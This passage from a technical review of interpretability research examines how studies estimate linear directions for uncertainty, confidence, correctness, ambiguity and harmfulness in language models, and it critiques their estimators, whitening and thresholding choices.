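*U-Space* avoids labels and fitting altogether. It builds a direction for each of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

1. For each kind, take a list of words that express doubt and a list that express certainty.
2. Find the vector in the model's output layer that raises each word's score. Multiply it by the transpose of the average Jacobian from a middle layer to the last one, which gives the direction in the middle layer that promotes the word.
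3. Average the directions for the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
4. Adjust the four resulting vectors until they are perpendicular to each other.

To score an answer, the method projects the activation at the end of the model's reasoning onto the four directions. It rescales the four projections to a fixed overall length, reduces the influence of negative values, and summarises the result in one number. It then multiplies this number by the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the reasoning. The entropy stays graded here, but it affects only the final score, not the directions.

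The test used three reasoning models and 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The table shows how well each score ranked wrong answers above right ones (AUROC), first among all answers and then among answers of similar length.

| Score | All answers | Similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Semantic entropy from ten samples | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
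| Supervised direction from honest and dishonest contrasts | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Word directions alone | – | 0.669 |
| Word directions times next-token entropy | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The word directions alone barely beat the average entropy, which needs no access to activations. They did better on one model (0.676 against 0.626) and worse on another (0.667 against 0.689). The product of the two scores beat each score alone in all three models, so the directions add information that the entropy lacks. The supervised direction did worse once length was held fixed, but it came from a contrast between honest and dishonest behaviour, so its result doesn't show how well a regression on entropy or accuracy would do.

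The rescaling also makes the score quite different from a projection onto a concept direction, because it keeps only the signs and proportions of the activation's projections onto the four directions and discards their overall size. An activation with a trace of all four kinds of doubt gets the same score as one with a great deal of all four in the same proportions.

To steer the models, the researchers added one category's direction at a time, scaled to a fraction of the activation's length. Adding the ambiguity direction while the model reasoned made it less confident in the affected passage, and steering could make models hesitate over simple questions. The main evidence is a set of example outputs without success rates, so it shows that the directions can induce doubt but not how reliably they do so.

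### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

A model's confidence can mean the confidence it reports or its probability of answering correctly. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, measured both. They measured accuracy as the share of correct answers among 50 samples per question. For stated confidence, they prompted the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve a problem, without solving it. They then fitted ridge regressions to predict each graded score from the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5 7B, the regressions explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on held-out data.

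The two weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it will state. But noise also makes estimated vectors closer to perpendicular, and whitening makes the estimates noisy. If each fitted vector has a cosine of 0.4 with the vector it estimates, and the two errors are independent, a true cosine of 0.26 would shrink to 0.26 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.04.

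Miao and Ungar also ran a test that is less open to this objection. They reduced the activations to 200 principal components and found ten predictive directions for each score. The confidence regression kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance after they removed the accuracy directions, and the accuracy regression kept 72% to 96% after they removed the confidence directions. When they removed a score's own directions, its explained variance fell to about zero. The overlap between the two sets of directions is therefore small, though not negligible at some layers.

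They also split both scores into high and low groups and took the difference between the group means for each score. On the prompt that asks only for confidence, the cosine between the confidence vector and the accuracy vector reached 0.26. On a prompt that asks for a rating and a solution together, it fell as low as −0.63. They call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect and suggest that the model treats effort as if it were confidence.

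A change in how the two scores correlate could produce the same numbers. In the model with one confounder, if two properties move the activation along perpendicular directions and have a correlation of ρ, their covariance vectors have a cosine of 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). Correlations of about 0.13 and −0.35 are therefore enough to give cosines of 0.26 and −0.63. If the joint prompt made the model state higher confidence on the problems it tended to get wrong, the cosine would be negative without any change in how the model represents either property. Least squares largely removes this effect when there is little noise, which may be one reason why the ridge vectors were closer to perpendicular. The ridge vectors also came from a separate prompt for each score, so the two sets of cosines aren't directly comparable.

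### Steering stated confidence

To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar asked the model each question under 11 framings meant to produce different levels of confidence. In one framing, they told the model it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and in another, they told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation of the runs with confidence below 25% from the mean of those above 75%. They then averaged these differences over questions.

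Comparing runs of the same question controls for topic and difficulty but not for framing, which differs between the runs. The framing with no added note was meant to give the highest confidence, 95% to 100%. Nearly all the low-confidence runs contained a note telling the model to be cautious, so the vector may partly encode the presence of such a note.

The cut also discards many of the runs. Five of the 11 framings aimed for levels entirely between 25% and 75%. A covariance vector computed within each question would use the discarded runs too.

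The vector nevertheless steered well. The table shows the average stated confidence on a set of mathematics problems at three strengths.

| Model | Strength −0.75 | No steering | Strength 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

Vectors from mathematics problems also worked on general-knowledge questions, though only weakly in Qwen. On trivia, they moved Llama's average confidence from 6% to 77%. Vectors from the original models also shifted the confidence of versions fine-tuned to follow instructions.

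Miao and Ungar then combined their two kinds of vector. They used a ridge probe to predict the model's accuracy on a question, and the difference of means to steer its stated confidence to that value. So they read with a whitened vector (a filter) and wrote with an unwhitened one (a pattern). The calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. However, they don't compare this with reporting the probe's prediction directly. The prediction would probably be at least as well calibrated, since it is the target of the steering, and steering is useful only if the model itself has to state the number.

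### Reading the activation before and after the question

The stated-confidence regression uses activations at the last token of the prompt for a confidence rating, just before the model writes the number. Its high R² may therefore reflect a number the model has almost finished computing rather than a state that existed before the request.

Martorell and Bianchi found such a difference for numeric ratings of wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They calculated each graded rating as the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the model gave each digit. They built the probes from two-valued contrasts between system prompts, so the ratings did not influence the directions. They read each probe over the model's previous response, before the rating question, and again at the token where the answer begins.

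Before the question, a probe had a significant positive association with its rating in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and in those it explained an average of 2.0% of the rating's variance. At the start of the answer, it explained 13.6% in the combinations with a significant positive association. The question moved the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous response moved it just as much.

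The ratings weren't specific either. A rating was more strongly associated with its own probe than with any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. A regression on that model's wellbeing ratings would therefore have picked up much of the interest direction, however precise the grades were.

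These results concern affective states, and stated confidence may behave differently. A model can check its confidence against the information it has about a question, but a rating of its wellbeing may not correspond to anything definite. Reading the same probe before and after the question would still work as a test for confidence, though. Miao and Ungar's accuracy regression already avoids the problem because its prompt doesn't mention confidence.

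### How many dimensions correctness needs

*The Confidence Manifold* studies correctness, despite its title, and uses binary labels. Cho and colleagues gave 11 models the correct and incorrect answers provided with each TruthfulQA question and recorded the activation at the last token. These labels describe a given text, whereas the share of correct answers among 50 samples describes the model's own behaviour. Logistic probes distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97.

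To find out how many dimensions carry this information, Cho and colleagues used partial least squares to reduce the activations to 1 to 32 components, then fitted a probe to them. For every model, the probe did best with 2 to 8 components.

| Model | 1 component | Best | 32 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3) | 0.621 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (3) | 0.751 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.828 | 0.896 (5) | 0.843 |
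| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2) | 0.939 |

The table doesn't establish Cho and colleagues' inference that correctness occupies a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions, because the probe always uses a single direction. As the number of components grows, that direction moves from the difference of means towards the least-squares direction. The peak therefore shows how much whitening the available examples can support, and the decline after it shows overfitting.

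Read this way, the results show that some whitening improved on the difference of means by 0.02 to 0.07 in every model, but too much was usually worse than none. The amount of whitening mattered even more on new kinds of question. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2 7B probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets. With five components, the AUROC was 0.64 on science questions, 0.61 on common-sense questions and 0.79 on fact checking. A probe on all 3,584 dimensions, which can whiten far more, scored 0.50, 0.47 and 0.69. This fits the earlier argument that whitening relies on correlations that may not hold in new data.

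Even the five-component probes transferred badly, and the direction seems to depend on the data. A probe trained on TruthfulQA scored below 0.5 on a set of made-up answers, meaning it ranked them mostly backwards. A probe trained on those answers separated them almost perfectly, but the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and the TruthfulQA direction was only 0.08. Training on three datasets at once raised the transfer scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the models with at least a billion parameters. A likely explanation is that some other feature, such as wording, varies with correctness in each dataset, and that combining datasets weakens these correlations.

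The interventions are better evidence about whether the direction matters than about how many dimensions the concept has. Adding the probe's weight vector while Qwen2 7B wrote its answers changed its error rate from 61% at the most negative strength to 52% at the most positive, while random vectors changed it by less than one percentage point. Erasing the correctness direction reduced detection to chance in all five models tested. Cho and colleagues point out that neither result bounds the number of dimensions, because removing one direction is always enough to erase a two-valued concept linearly.

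The study uses a method that learns a k-dimensional subspace by swapping parts of activations. The method replaces the part of a correct example's activation that lies in the subspace with the same part from an incorrect example, and looks for the subspace where this swap best reverses the prediction of correctness. The best k was between 1 and 5. In GPT-2 Large, one dimension was best, with an AUROC of 0.784 against 0.750 for 32 dimensions. The differences are also small in the other models, and the study reports them only as detection scores, not as changes in what the model writes.

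### Directions for ambiguity

A model can be uncertain because a question has more than one reading. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) started from pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and the other rewritten to remove the ambiguity. They computed a separate difference of means for pragmatic, lexical, scopal and syntactic ambiguity. The label is binary by design, although one could grade ambiguity by the number of readings or by how often annotators disagree.

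To choose a layer, they asked the model whether a sentence was ambiguous and measured how far each vector shifted its answer. They preferred the layer where steering shifted the answer more for ambiguous sentences than for clear ones. This makes sense if the aim is better calibration, but a concept direction in the usual sense might have the same effect on both kinds of sentence, and this rule would then not select it.

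Steering with these vectors had weak effects on the model's judgments and improved calibration only sporadically. Nikas and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the activations outside the space that the four directions span. They compared this with the same fine-tuning without a penalty, and with a penalty that used a random space of the same size. On a set of ambiguous questions, the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B was:

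| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Steering | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuning, random space | 0.136 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuning, ambiguity space | 0.090 |

Fine-tuning alone accounts for most of the improvement. The ambiguity directions add the last 0.04, and this gain doesn't come merely from restricting the updates, since restricting them to a random space didn't have the same effect. On a second measure, which also reflects how useful the confidence is for decisions, the three fine-tuned versions scored almost the same, between 0.774 and 0.778. Nikas and colleagues caution that they haven't shown ambiguity to be a better choice than other concepts, such as difficulty.

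### Harmfulness and refusal

A judge who rates replies will usually rate a refusal as harmless, so a harmfulness direction fitted to replies can turn out to be largely a refusal direction with the opposite sign. The risk depends on how many of the harmless replies are refusals, which can vary widely between benchmarks. In *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026), refusals made up 31% of Llama 3.1 8B's safe replies on WildGuard and 85% on S-Eval. Comparing harmful with safe replies on S-Eval therefore mostly means comparing answers with refusals. A plain difference of means also worked better as a detector for this model and benchmark than for the other five combinations, with an F1 score of 0.886 and the fewest false alarms.

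Garg and colleagues use graded harmfulness scores, but they compute them from two-valued labels. They first learn 800 recurring activation patterns, which they call concepts, and assign every token to the nearest one. Suppose concept c occurs in N responses, of which H are harmful, and r is the overall share of harmful responses. They estimate

p = (H + 10r)/(N + 10),

which pulls rare concepts towards the overall rate. They then rescale p to a score of −1 for purely safe concepts, 0 for the overall rate and 1 for purely harmful ones. For example, if a third of all responses are harmful and a concept occurs in 50 responses, 40 of them harmful, then p is 0.72 and the score is 0.58.

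The score measures how reliably a pattern occurs in harmful responses, not how harmful those responses are. A pattern that appears only in mildly harmful responses scores higher than one that appears in the most harmful responses and also in some harmless ones. Averaging a judge's ratings from 1 to 5 over the responses in which each pattern occurs would distinguish these cases.

The grades have no effect on the steering direction either. For each harmful concept, *TRACE* finds the harmless concept with the closest mean activation and uses the difference between the two means as the direction. The score only sets how far to rotate the activation. In Qwen3 8B on WildGuard, the results were:

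| Method | Successful attacks | Refusals where the reply was safe |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 87% | 25% |
| Refusal direction, always added | 0% | 97% |
| Refusal direction, added when the prompt meets a condition | 28% | 49% |
| *TRACE* | 31% | 25% |

Adding the refusal direction makes the model refuse almost everything, harmful or not, so pushing a model to refuse differs from making it recognise harm. The result is weaker evidence that *TRACE* has found a harmfulness direction separate from refusal. *TRACE* steers selectively because it edits only about 11% of tokens in safe responses, compared with 63% in harmful ones. In harmful responses, its edits often lead towards refusal. Among the edits with clear labels, the most common moved activations from a concept for cyberattack guides to one for refusing requests for information. The main results also don't include a version that edits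 every harmful concept equally, so we can't tell whether the graded scores helped.

*TRACE* scored far higher than the difference of means at detection on WildGuard (for Qwen, an F1 of 0.835 against 0.525). But it feeds the whole sequence of activations into a recurrent network, so this comparison doesn't test ways of estimating a direction.

### When probes and mean differences disagree

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) compared estimators more directly in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*. They recorded activations in four small models on 400 posts from one collection and 600 from another, half of them about self-harm. At each layer they fitted a logistic probe. They also projected the activations onto the difference of means and measured the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

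The models ranked differently on the two measures. Gemma 3 4B had the best or nearly the best probe on both collections, but the smallest gap along the difference of means. We can compare the measures on one scale by converting d into the AUROC it would imply if the projections were normally distributed with equal variances.

| Model | First collection: probe | First: mean difference | Second collection: probe | Second: mean difference |
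|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The difference of means does about as well as the probe in three of the models but much worse in Gemma. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that Gemma's information about self-harm is spread across the activation space rather than concentrated in one direction. As with Tam's partisan tweets, though, the probe's advantage may come only from giving less weight to coordinates that vary a lot. Gemma's activations are large. Its two groups were 6,767 units apart on the second collection, while Llama 3.2 1B's were 3.1 units apart on the first.

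The size of the activations also affected how strongly the penalty constrained the probes, because the researchers used the same penalty in every model and didn't rescale the activations first. If activations are a hundred times larger, the weights that produce the same output are a hundred times smaller, and the squared penalty on them is ten thousand times smaller. The penalty therefore had almost no effect in Gemma but may have had a substantial effect in the Llama models, where it would keep the probe close to the difference of means. Some of the apparent contrast between the models could come from this difference in the penalty's effect.

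### The missing comparison

No published study of entropy, confidence or harmfulness appears to have fitted both a graded score and a thresholded version of the same score to the same activations, with the same amount of whitening. This comparison would show what is lost by thresholding.

| Study | Label | Graded or cut | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Entropy Probes* and *SEReDeEP* | Semantic entropy | Cut | Logistic regression |
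| *U-Space* | None | – | Contrasts between words |
| Miao and Ungar, detection | Accuracy and stated confidence | Graded | Ridge regression |
| Miao and Ungar, steering | Stated confidence | Cut, middle dropped | Difference of means |
| Martorell and Bianchi | Ratings from 0 to 9 | Graded, but not used for fitting | Difference of means with partial whitening |
| Cho and colleagues | Correctness of a given answer | Two-valued | Partial least squares and logistic regression |
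| Nikas and colleagues | Ambiguity | Two-valued | Difference of means |
| Garg and colleagues | Harmfulness of a response | Two-valued | Differences between concept means |
| Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros | Self-harm | Two-valued | Logistic regression and difference of means |

Miao and Ungar come closest to comparing graded with two-valued labels. They describe fitting ridge regressions to either two-valued correctness or the share of correct answers, but they don't report the two side by side. For stated confidence, they compute one vector by ridge regression on the graded scores and another as a difference of means after thresholding, but they don't measure the angle between them. That angle would also reflect whitening and the 11 framings, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

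For labels other than entropy, confidence and harmfulness, the closest comparisons are by Davarmanesh and colleagues and by Cyberey and colleagues, but both changed other things besides the threshold.
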